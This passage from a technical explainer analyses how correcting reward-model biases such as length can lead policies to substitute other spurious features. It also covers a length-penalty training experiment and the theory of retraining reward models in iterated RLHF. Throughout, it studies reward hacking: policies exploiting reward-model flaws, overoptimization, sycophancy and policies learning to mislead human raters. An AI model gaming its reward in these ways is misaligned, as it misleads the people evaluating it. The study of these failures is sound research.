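Refitting the features to r′ gives a coefficient of exactly zero for φ₁ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Developers who check the corrected model on the data they used to estimate g₁ will therefore always find that it no longer relies on φ₁.

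Lamparth and colleagues judge whether a correction worked by comparing two policies, the exponential tilts of r and r′, with the same β and reference policy. They look at the changes in mean true reward and in the mean of every other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if the average true reward on the audit distribution does not vary with it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

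| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Length is an awkward case for this scheme because the definition has to treat it as either spurious or relevant, and it is partly both. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more.

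### One audit, four outcomes

The proof uses a setting simple enough to solve by hand. A response consists of three numbers, which we call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality. The learned reward is length + confidence + quality, so the reward model is right about quality but also rewards two things it shouldn't. In the audit data, the three numbers are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution.

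The correction removes length and leaves confidence plus quality. On the audit data, this looks like a clear improvement. Mean squared error falls from 2 to 1, ranking accuracy rises from 69.6% to 75%, and reliance on length falls from 1 to 0.

Now consider four possible reference policies. Under each of them, every feature still has mean 0 and variance 1, but length may be correlated with confidence or with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated throughout. If Σ is the matrix of these correlations and c lists the coefficients of a linear reward, the exponential tilt is another bell-shaped distribution with the same correlations and with mean

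Σc / β

Rewarding one feature therefore also shifts every feature correlated with it. The original reward has c = (1, 1, 1) and the corrected one has c = (0, 1, 1), so the correction changes the mean by minus the first column of Σ, divided by β. Mean confidence changes by −(correlation of length with confidence)/β, and mean true reward by −(correlation of length with quality)/β. With β = 1, the four policies give:

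| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Mean confidence, original → corrected | Mean true reward, original → corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, so the misplaced reward for length happened to raise quality, and removing it lowers quality by half a point. In the first row, longer answers tend to be worse, so the same correction raises quality by half a point.

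The audit figures are the same in all four rows because none of them depends on the reference policy. The same is true of any statistic computed from the two learned rewards, the true reward and the features on the audit data, including ranking accuracy, win rates, calibration and reliance on a feature. A larger audit set, extra features or harder comparisons would not change this. The transfer bounds that start from an average error do not conflict with the theorem, because they include a quantity that depends on the optimized policy, such as the coverage coefficient or the KL divergence.

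The corrected policies have the same mean confidence and mean true reward in every row. The rows differ in what the developers would have got without the correction, so the developers cannot learn from the audit whether correcting the reward model was worth it.

The definition of "substitution" also includes any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. In the third row, confidence falls from 1.5 to 1, so the change counts as substitution although the policy exploits confidence less than before. The proof works equally well if length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Confidence then rises from 0.5 to 1 when the reward for length disappears, which fits the name better.

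### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that four such reference policies exist, not how often real corrections fail, and all four policies differ from the audit distribution. If the developers audit on the reference policy itself and know β, they can estimate the mean under each optimized policy without training anything, by weighting the audited responses by exp(r/β) for one policy and by exp(r′/β) for the other. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception but warn that these estimates are unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses the reference policy rarely gives.

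The estimate can be badly wrong. In the earlier three-answer example, reweighting a typical sample that misses the exploit would predict a true reward of about 0.23 at β = 1, when the actual value is −0.084.

A second construction keeps the reference policy fixed and changes the audit distribution. The learned reward now also includes the square of length, so the slope of a straight-line fit depends on how long the audited responses are. If their average length matches the reference policy's, the slope is 1, and removing it lowers the true reward by 0.10. If they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the slope is −1.4. Removing this negative slope increases the reward for length, and the true reward rises by 0.14. Two teams could therefore apply the same procedure to the same reward model and each bring its measured reliance on length to zero, yet one would lower the true reward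 and the other would raise it.

All of these failures require correlated features in the policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues checked for one such correlation in 14,375 replies that eight language models gave to people asking a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had found the poster at fault. After controlling for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than replies that did not. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict, leniency was not reliably associated with length. If a policy's endorsing replies are shorter, penalizing length could make it more flattering. However, the data are observational and involve no training, so they show only that one condition for substitution is present.

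### Rankings cannot detect a change of scale

Another problem with ranking scores remains even if the reference policy never changes. Rankings don't depend on the scale of the scores, but rescaling the scores affects the exponential tilt in the same way as changing β. A correction usually changes the scale as a side effect, and therefore how strongly training optimizes the scores.

In the example above, removing length lowers the root-mean-square score on the audit data from √3 to √2. Multiplying the corrected scores by 1.22 would restore the original scale. Training without this rescaling is equivalent to training on the rescaled scores with a β that is 22% higher. Some of the change in the policy may therefore come from weaker optimization rather than from removing length.

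A correction can also increase the scale of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues give a case in which length has a coefficient of 0.5, confidence and quality each have a coefficient of 1, and length is negatively correlated with both. Length partly cancels the other two, so removing it raises the mean squared score from 1.25 to 2. The reward model would look milder to developers, with one bias fewer, but training would push harder on the biases that remain. A correction can change ranking accuracy by reordering the scores, but ranking accuracy does not measure their scale. Developers can easily rescale the corrected scores to their old spread, or at least report the spread before and after.

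### Measuring the trained policies

A companion theorem states that the outcome can be identified from the responses of the two optimized policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. This follows because the table of outcomes uses only changes in mean true reward and mean features, and both can be measured from those responses.

This makes the theorem close to a restatement of the definitions, and the difficulty is in obtaining its inputs. These include the true reward of the new responses, which nobody observes directly, and a complete list of spurious features. If the list contains only length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a policy that starts inventing quotations can still pass. Lamparth and colleagues write that a good result certifies "no substitution within the measured panel".

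Such a list can leave out a lot. The paper cites an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model used in the paper's own training experiment. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language model acting as judge marked down. These included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to list.

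The measurements also compare only averages. If half of a policy's answers become much more confident and the other half much less, mean confidence can stay the same, and the test then detects no change. Because measured means are almost never exactly equal, the test also has to treat small differences as zero. By default, Lamparth and colleagues ignore any difference within sampling noise. This is sensible, but it makes a small experiment more likely than a large one to find that no other feature changed.

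### A length penalty in training

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against the Skywork reward model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average of its group. They left the reward model's score unchanged in one condition, subtracted 4 points per 100 response tokens in the second, and subtracted 8 in the third. They ran each condition with four random seeds for 600 steps, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied user requests.

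They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. For TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
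| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the penalty, responses were 17% shorter than without it and MMLU accuracy held steady, but accuracy on free-form questions fell by 15 percentage points and the policy became slightly more confident. Developers who tracked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left free-form accuracy and confidence about where they had started, so RLHF in general did not cause these changes.

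A plausible mechanism is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Fein and colleagues found that overconfidence persists as a bias in five strong reward models, and Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which appending a higher stated confidence to a response raised the score reward models gave it.

The fall in accuracy is clearer than the role of confidence in it. Under the strongest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide (0.29 to 0.52), but it lies below the interval without a penalty (0.53 to 0.58). The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, of which 0.15 came from falling accuracy and only 0.04 from rising confidence. A rise of four points in confidence seems too small to explain a fall of fifteen points in accuracy. This is still harmful substitution by the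 definitions above, because another spurious feature changed and the true reward (here, TriviaQA accuracy) fell. But the definitions do not require the first change to have caused the second, and the penalty may have damaged the policy's free-form answers in some other way.

Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model relied more on confidence when scoring the new policy's responses, which would have been a more direct test. They also did not count refusals. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one training set, and the trivia questions differ in kind from the training prompts. With the weaker penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy had borderline statistical significance. Sycophancy did not change significantly with either penalty, but the starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user questioned them, which left limited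 room for it to get worse.

### Published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. The first, post-hoc reward calibration, fits a smooth curve of score against length across all responses and subtracts it from the scores. The second, from Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in the reward model's final internal representation that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it.

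Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and best-of-N sampling (N = 64) selected the one that each reward model scored highest. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Lamparth's team fitted the corrections on some of the prompts and tested them on others.

On AlpacaEval, with all prompts pooled, the curve method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which almost eliminated the bias by that measure. But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, and the results within prompts were different. The middle column below gives the length-adjusted share of comparisons that the corrected model's choices won against the uncorrected model's.

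| Reward model | Correlation with length within AlpacaEval prompts, before → after | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| RewardBench 2 team's Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
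| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

Three of the five reward models switched from favouring long responses to favouring short ones. The average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. It also rose on the mathematics problems, from 0.076 to 0.096, where all the corrected models favoured longer responses.

A small example shows how pooling can produce this. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 320 words that both score 3. Within each prompt, the score does not depend on length, but across the pooled data, each extra 100 words goes with about one extra point. Subtracting that trend leaves the longer answer to each prompt about 0.2 points below the shorter one, so the adjusted scores favor short answers.

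The published check did fail, but this is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem. Both correlations come from responses by the same unoptimized language model, so an auditor with fixed data could have computed the within-prompt figure and noticed the problem. Even the within-prompt figure does not predict the outcome, since the smallest Skywork model had the largest reversal and yet its choices improved slightly. The win rates are all within two points of 50%, and they still depend somewhat on length after adjustment, so the clearest harm in the table is one model's loss of 3.6 points in mathematics accuracy.

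The correction by Fein and colleagues did better. On AlpacaEval, it moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five models and won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons for four of them. For the RewardBench 2 team's model, it reduced the measured bias, moving the correlation from −0.061 to −0.011, but made the choices worse, winning only 46.2% of comparisons.

Results from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, suggest that a correction can look different on a trained policy's own responses. A DPO policy has an implied reward, β · log(π/π_ref), which can take the place of r in the theory. Lamparth and colleagues report that Park, Rafailov and colleagues found this implied reward only weakly correlated with length on the preference data but substantially correlated with it on the trained policy's responses.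 Even with a length penalty in training, length explained 19% to 37% of the variance of the implied reward on those responses in 11 of 12 settings.

### What thirty published papers report

The evidence that the companion theorem requires is rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to certify success.

In five of them, the measured quality of the policy's responses fell in at least one setting. For two of the five, that evidence comes from the re-test above, including the correction by Fein and colleagues, whose team shares several members with the survey's. Another of the five balanced the training data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On one dataset this reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. When a different team trained a policy with the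 same method, its responses shrank from 198 tokens before training to 125, and they lost to the uncorrected policy's responses more often than they won.

Twelve more works found that the trained policy improved but did not report how a stated list of other features changed. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) is a typical case. It trains the reward model on extra pairs, some with similar content and different lengths, others with different content and similar lengths. In the survey's summary, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its responses got shorter. The gain is large and the method may well have worked, but nobody checked whether the policy also became more confident or more sycophantic, so success, contaminated success and harmful substitution all remain possible. Harmful substitution is possible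 despite the higher win rate because a win rate is only a stand-in for true reward and may not show the damage, just as MMLU did not in the length-penalty experiment.

The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a trained policy's quality. Several of them tested only the reward model.

The survey covers only what researchers report, so a method without a certificate has not necessarily failed. The standard is also strict, because under the exact definitions any change in another spurious feature rules out a clean success. Still, a few features would have been easy to measure. None of the 30 works tracked the trained policy's confidence, although correcting for length is likely to change it.

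### The checklist and its cost

Lamparth and colleagues ask anyone who claims to have removed a bias from a reward model to do four things:

1. Optimize against both the original and the corrected reward model, by best-of-N or a short training run, and report the change in true reward.
2. Report how other features changed in the optimized policy's responses, with length, confidence and sycophancy as the minimum.
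3. Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.
4. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families, and estimate the correction from differences between responses to the same prompt.

They add two tests for particular cases. If the true reward does not improve, developers should try weaker versions of the correction. If it improves at half strength, for example, the full correction overshot. If no strength helps, the correction probably removed something informative about quality. Developers should also estimate the correction on two different audit sets, for example one labeled by humans and one by a language model, and see whether the outcomes agree.

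The third item takes almost no compute. The first and fourth together require four combinations of reward model and reference policy, which makes 16 training runs at four seeds per combination. A second audit set adds another corrected reward model, bringing the total to 24 runs. For comparison, the length-penalty experiment took 12 runs with a 3-billion-parameter policy, small enough for a single GPU. Training a large model this many times would take far more compute, which is why the checklist allows best-of-N.

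Best-of-N needs no training, but it can behave quite differently from the exponential tilt, as the three-answer example showed. A closer substitute is to draw N responses and pick one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β), which converges to the tilt as N grows. Like best-of-N, this method can miss a rare exploit, because it can only pick the exploit if it appears among the N responses.

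The work of measuring the true reward is harder to reduce, because every comparison needs people, or an automated judge, to rate responses that did not exist when the developers collected their preference data. The judge must also be independent of the reward model. If both follow the same written criteria, they may miss the same flaws, and the judge's ratings will rise along with the learned reward whether or not the answers improve. The results apply only to the reference policies and the β that the developers tested, so a team that switches to a new base model has to measure again.

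## Performative stability: when a reward model fits the data its own policy produces

Developers can retrain the reward model on data collected from the optimized policy. A new policy trained against the retrained model will then produce different responses again. Researchers call this cycle iterated RLHF. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which such a cycle converges, but convergence does not guarantee that the resulting reward model is good.

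### Risk, stability and optimality

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the outcomes. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for a model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on its own data:

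PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model fits its data better:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ)

We test whether a model is stable by comparing all models on the data it produced, and whether it is optimal by evaluating each model on the data that model would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not minimize the performative risk. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, where the feature X is +1 or −1, and its loss is the squared error. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own effect on the coin and ε is the influence of the prediction. Retraining on data from model θ gives μ + εθ, so the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε). Minimizing the performative risk gives θ = μ/(1 −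 2ε).

When μ = ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on toward 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the stable model assigns heads a 75% probability when X = 1, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 0.333 and assigns heads an 83.3% probability when the true probability is 76.7%. Its loss is still lower, at 0.1833 compared with 0.1875, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

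### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions:

- The loss is smooth. Moving θ or z by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. (The paper's symbol for L is β.)
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward in θ at a rate of at least γ everywhere.
- The data distribution has sensitivity ε: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖. The earth mover's distance W₁ is the least average distance that one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

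Retraining two models once leaves them at most εL/γ times as far apart as they were. So if ε < γ/L, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. If εL/γ is ½, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. Without strong convexity, it can fail however small ε is. For example, if the loss is Lyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and y always equal to εθ, the model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining from any other start jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. They also construct failures for losses that are not smooth and for ε ≥ γ/L. If the data can change abruptly, there may be no stable model. For example, if the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, every prediction produces data that a different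 prediction would fit better.

Retraining can converge to a model with high performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2εL_z/γ of each other, where L_z bounds how fast the loss changes with z. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. For example, suppose the loss is ½θ² − θz, with one parameter θ and z equal to 0.75θ. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0. The performative risk is −¼θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

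### Training a policy as a form of deployment

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) apply this framework to reward models. Deploying a reward model means training a policy on it, and D(θ) contains that policy's responses. They argue that the convergence theorem does not apply, because developers usually train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. The mapping from reward models to data is then not ε-sensitive.

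They do not prove this, but a simple example without a KL penalty shows it. If two answers score 1.00 and 1.01, the optimal policy always gives the second. If the first score rises by 0.02, the optimal policy always gives the first. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) studies such jumps and argues that a misspecified reward can cause them in RLHF.

The exact exponential tilt can't jump like this. Let Δ(y) be the change in the learned reward and M its largest absolute value. Phase the change in gradually by using the reward r + tΔ, with t going from 0 to 1, and let π_t be the tilt at each stage. Differentiating gives

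dπ_t(y)/dt = π_t(y) · (Δ(y) − E[Δ]) / β

where the expectation is under π_t. The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It therefore grows at a rate of at most E|Δ − E[Δ]| / (2β). Values between −M and M lie, on average, no further than M from their mean, so

total variation distance ≤ M / (2β)

This bound can't be improved for small changes, because it is nearly exact when two answers are equally likely and one score rises by M while the other falls by M. In the three-answer example at β = 1, lowering the exploit's score from 6 to 5 shifts 14% of the probability, which is below the bound of 50%.

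So a stronger KL penalty makes retraining more stable but weakens optimization. Suppose that no two data points are more than H apart and that scores change by at most K per unit change in the parameters. Then ε is at most KH/(2β), and the theorem's sensitivity condition holds if β > KHL/(2γ). This threshold applies to ratings of single responses, and it doubles for comparisons because each involves two responses.

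Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001 in their experiments. At that value the bound is 5,000 times M, so it allows the policy to change completely unless the scores move by less than 0.0002. Their argument is therefore compatible with the bound. A penalty this weak guarantees almost nothing, although a short PPO run may move the policy less than the exact tilt does.

The strong convexity condition is a more serious obstacle, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Even for a linear reward model, the Bradley–Terry loss flattens at large score differences, with curvature falling from 0.25 when two scores are equal to 0.0025 when they differ by 6. Most of γ would have to come from weight decay, which distorts the scores by penalizing large parameters.

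Later work relaxes this condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data distribution as a function of the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and does not require convexity in the parameters. This dependence on predictions suits the exponential tilt, because the policy depends on the reward model only through its scores. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) uses a weaker kind of stability, in which small adjustments to the model would not noticeably improve its fit to the data its policy produces.

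### Why the true reward is a fixed point

Under some idealized assumptions, retraining works without any limit on sensitivity. Hardt (2026) explains why in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. For a sufficiently flexible model, the best prediction at a given input depends only on the labels at that input. If deployment makes some inputs more common and others rarer, it changes how much each input counts in the average loss, but not the best prediction at any of them. The old and new distributions only need to have the same support, meaning that every input possible under one is possible under the other.

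A reward model's training input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the response the annotator preferred. Suppose that people's preferences between two given responses do not depend on the reward model in use, and that the class of reward models contains the true reward. With unlimited comparisons, the best fit is then the true reward, whichever policy wrote the responses. The true reward is therefore the only fixed point of retraining, up to a constant added to each prompt's scores. Retraining reaches it in one round, however abruptly PPO changes the policy.

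The support condition holds for the exponential tilt and for best-of-N, which never reduce a response's probability to zero. It can fail for the chi-squared policy, which drops low-scoring responses. The next dataset then contains no evidence about the dropped responses, so many reward models fit it equally well. Drawing some responses from the reference policy avoids the problem.

Under these assumptions, though, the original reward model would already have been correct. Developers retrain because the assumptions fail.

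### When the reward model cannot represent the true reward

If the reward model is misspecified, its best fit changes with the policy. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the estimated direction for improving the policy is then also wrong, so even unlimited training may miss the best policy. They respond by reweighting the training data.

The three-answer example can show what retraining does in this case. Suppose the reward model sees only how confident an answer sounds, with confidence 0 for the ordinary answer, 1 for the good one and 3 for the exploit. It scores an answer as s times its confidence. Annotators rate each answer at its true reward (0, 1 and −1), and developers fit s by least squares:

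s = (p_good − 3 · p_exploit) / (p_good + 9 · p_exploit)

where the p's are the current policy's probabilities. On the reference policy's answers, this gives s = 0.89. At β = 1, retraining then gives 0.54, 0.72, 0.63 and so on, and it converges to 0.66. At β = 0.5 it never settles, and s ends up alternating between about 0.90 and −0.02. The higher score makes the exploit common, the new data push the score down, the exploit almost disappears, and the next fit raises the score again. Retraining stops converging when β falls below about 0.6.

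There is a stable reward model at β = 0.5, even though retraining doesn't reach it. Each row of the table shows a reward model and the policy that results from it:

| Reward model (β = 0.5) | s | Exploit's share | Mean squared error on its own policy's answers | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the reference policy | 0.89 | 12.3% | 1.65 | 0.226 |
| Stable | 0.49 | 1.6% | 0.153 | 0.208 |
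| Highest true reward | 0.75 | 6.3% | 0.68 | 0.249 |
| Very low performative risk | −5 | 0.0% | 0.0002 | 0.000 |

The stable reward model still has a sizeable error, because no value of s fits all three answers. Its error is much smaller than the original reward model's, but its policy has a slightly lower true reward. Performative optimality would be an even worse goal, because performative risk measures how well the reward model predicts ratings, and a policy whose answers are easy to rate can be useless. With s = −5, for example, the policy gives only ordinary answers, which the reward model scores perfectly, but the true reward is zero.

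A stable reward model can have no error on the data its policy produces and still lead to a bad policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a case in which a response is a vector y and the true reward is a bell-shaped peak around one ideal response. The reward model is linear, with score w · y. The policy maximizes this score minus a penalty (β/2)‖y‖², which gives y = w/β. They prove that retraining never changes the direction of w, so the policy moves along a straight line. It goes past the best point on that line and stops at a worse one.

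In their neural-network experiment, true reward peaks at 10 at (2.5, 2.5), with the other coordinates zero, and falls off as exp(−0.2 · distance²) from there. With these constants and β = 0.02, their formula implies that if w starts along the first axis and there is no weight decay, the policy settles on that axis, 5.34 units from the origin. The reward model predicts a reward of 0.57 there, which exactly matches the true reward. But another point on that axis has a true reward of 2.87, and the ideal response has a reward of 10.

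A linear reward model with w = (0.05, 0.05) would have led the policy to the ideal response, but it would have predicted a reward of only 0.25 for it. Retraining would correct this underestimate by making w larger, which would push the policy past the peak and end with a true reward of 0.97. In this setting, the reward model that leads to the best policy is badly wrong about that policy's response, so retraining replaces it.

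This contradicts a claim by Wolf and colleagues, who write that a stable reward model "would not be over-optimised". If developers train a policy from zero against the stable reward model in the first calculation, the learned reward rises until the policy reaches 5.34 units, but the true reward peaks at 2.87 when the policy is at 2.5 units and then falls to 0.57. This is overoptimization, and retraining the reward model on the final policy's response would not reveal it, because the model already scores that response correctly. The claim holds when the class of reward models contains the true reward and the data cover every response.

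Gauthier and colleagues attribute the failure to standard training treating the reward model as fixed, which ignores how the policy's responses affect the next reward model. In the linear case, a fully retrained reward model predicts the true reward of whatever response the policy gives. A policy that took retraining into account would therefore maximize the true reward minus the penalty. In ablations with small neural networks, the failure was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward.

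Perfect predictions do not guarantee a low performative risk either. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models that predict how likely their environment is to respond to them in each possible way. Most such problems have a fixed point where the predictions are perfect, but the score of those predictions (the negative of the performative risk) can still be arbitrarily bad. For example, a correct forecast of 50% for a fair coin scores worse than a correct forecast of 99% for a loaded one.

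### Finite data

A reward model that could represent the true reward may still fail to learn it from a limited sample. Suppose that in the original three-answer example, developers discover the exploit and retrain the reward model until every score is correct. At β = 0.5, the next policy gives the exploit about once in 12,000 answers. If they then collect 10,000 pairs from this policy, there is a 19% chance that none contains the exploit. A reward model trained from scratch on those pairs alone could score the exploit at 6 again, and a policy trained against it would then give the exploit 99% of the time. Keeping the earlier data in the training set prevents this.

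The theory is of little help in choosing sample sizes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on samples gets within δ of the stable model, but the number of samples per round grows like (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. If εδ is 0.1, ten dimensions require on the order of ten billion samples, and a representation of a written response would have far more dimensions. The result also requires ε to be below half the threshold that applies with unlimited data.

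### Raters who respond to the policy

The fixed-point argument also assumed that the labels do not depend on the reward model. Hardt's main results concern what happens when they do. Let the average rating of an input be

R + b · r

where R is a stable signal that does not depend on the model, r is the deployed model's score, and b is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt's symbol for b is β.) People might, for instance, come to like a style because the policy uses it so often. Without regularization, the stable model is R/(1 − b), and retraining converges to it if b is between −1 and 1.

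With b = 0.5, the stable reward model is twice the true reward. It ranks responses correctly, but the exponential tilt behaves as if β were half as large. The damage is greater if feedback differs between responses. Suppose a plain answer has a true reward of 1 and no feedback, while a flattering one has a true reward of 0.4 and b = 0.8. Their stable scores are 1 and 2, so the reward model ranks the worse answer higher.

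Hardt shows that regularization can control the feedback. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared score changes the stable score to R/(1 + δ − b), and retraining converges for any positive b below 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the plain answer correctly scores higher than the flattering one, at 0.50 against 0.33. Rescaling the scores to a fixed overall size after each round also helps. If b is positive and the same for all inputs, the rescaled scores converge to the right proportions however strong the feedback is, unless they start exactly reversed. Both results assume that feedback is proportional to the deployed score, which nobody has established for people who rate chatbots.

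A related problem arises when the reward model labels some of its own training data. Hardt analyses language models that train on a mixture of real and generated text, and the same algebra applies to preference labels. If 10% of the labels in each round come from people and the current reward model supplies the rest, the error in the predicted preferences shrinks by 10% per round, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds. If developers instead train on all labels accumulated so far, the error after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), so a tenfold reduction takes about ten billion rounds.

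Raters can also be consistently wrong. *The Policy Cliff* discusses a 2024 study of "unintended sophistry", in which RLHF taught a policy to exploit biases in human evaluation. Retraining on more labels from the same people does not correct these errors, because it converges to whatever they approve of, and the resulting reward model passes every test that uses their labels.

### Stable mixtures of models

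Retraining can alternate between models forever, and a single stable model may not exist. Above the convergence threshold, finding a stable model is PPAD-complete, or as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the sensitivity is finite. Farina and Perdomo (2026) report this result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* and avoid the difficulty by looking instead for a stable mixture of models, from which the developer draws one at random to deploy. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

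The theorem needs no assumption about how the data respond to the model. It applies to any algorithm with low regret, where regret is the total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If developers choose one of the T models at random, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret/T. For squared or logarithmic loss, this error shrinks roughly as 1/T.

The earlier example with no stable model has a stable mixture. The developer predicts ½ half the time, and the outcome is 0. The rest of the time, the developer predicts slightly less than ½, and the outcome is 1. The average loss is about ¼, and no single prediction does better on this data.

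Fitting each new model to the data from all previous rounds is one algorithm with low regret for such losses. In the confidence example at β = 0.5, this stops the oscillation, and s moves gradually toward its stable value of 0.49. Training each time on equal parts reference data and latest data does not stop it, and s alternates between about 0.87 and 0.07. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, prove that if a share a of the data never depends on the model, the threshold for ε rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a), which is 2 for an equal split. The threshold gives a sufficient condition for convergence, which the confidence example does not meet even when the threshold is doubled. The exploit has a confidence of 3, so it counts nine times as much as the good answer in the least-squares fit and outweighs the reference data as soon as it becomes common.

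The guarantee for mixtures covers a random choice among all the reward models from the run, but not the last model on its own, which is the one developers would normally keep. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that developers can turn a stable mixture into a single stable model under the original conditions of a well-behaved loss and weak enough sensitivity. A neural reward model trained with a small β is unlikely to meet these conditions. A stable mixture also offers no more protection against misspecification than a stable model does, because each is only the best available fit to its own data.

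### Performative reinforcement learning

One can also treat the reward model as a part of the policy's environment that changes after each retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies policies that change their environment's rewards and transitions (how one situation leads to the next). A policy is stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces, and optimal if it earns the highest reward once the environment has responded.

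They give an example with one situation and two actions. If the policy chooses action A with probability q, then A gives a reward of ½ − εq and B gives ½ + εq. Always choosing B is stable because both actions then give a reward of ½. Choosing A a quarter of the time raises the average reward to ½ + ε/8, because sometimes taking the worse action increases the reward for the better one.

Performative optimality is a better goal for policies than for reward models. If developers fit a reward model to ratings by least squares, and the model can add a constant to all its scores, its average score on that data equals the average rating. So if the ratings are accurate, the policy that scores highest under a reward model retrained on its own outputs also has the highest true reward, even if the reward model is misspecified. This result does not carry over directly to comparisons, because they leave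 the zero point of the scores undetermined.

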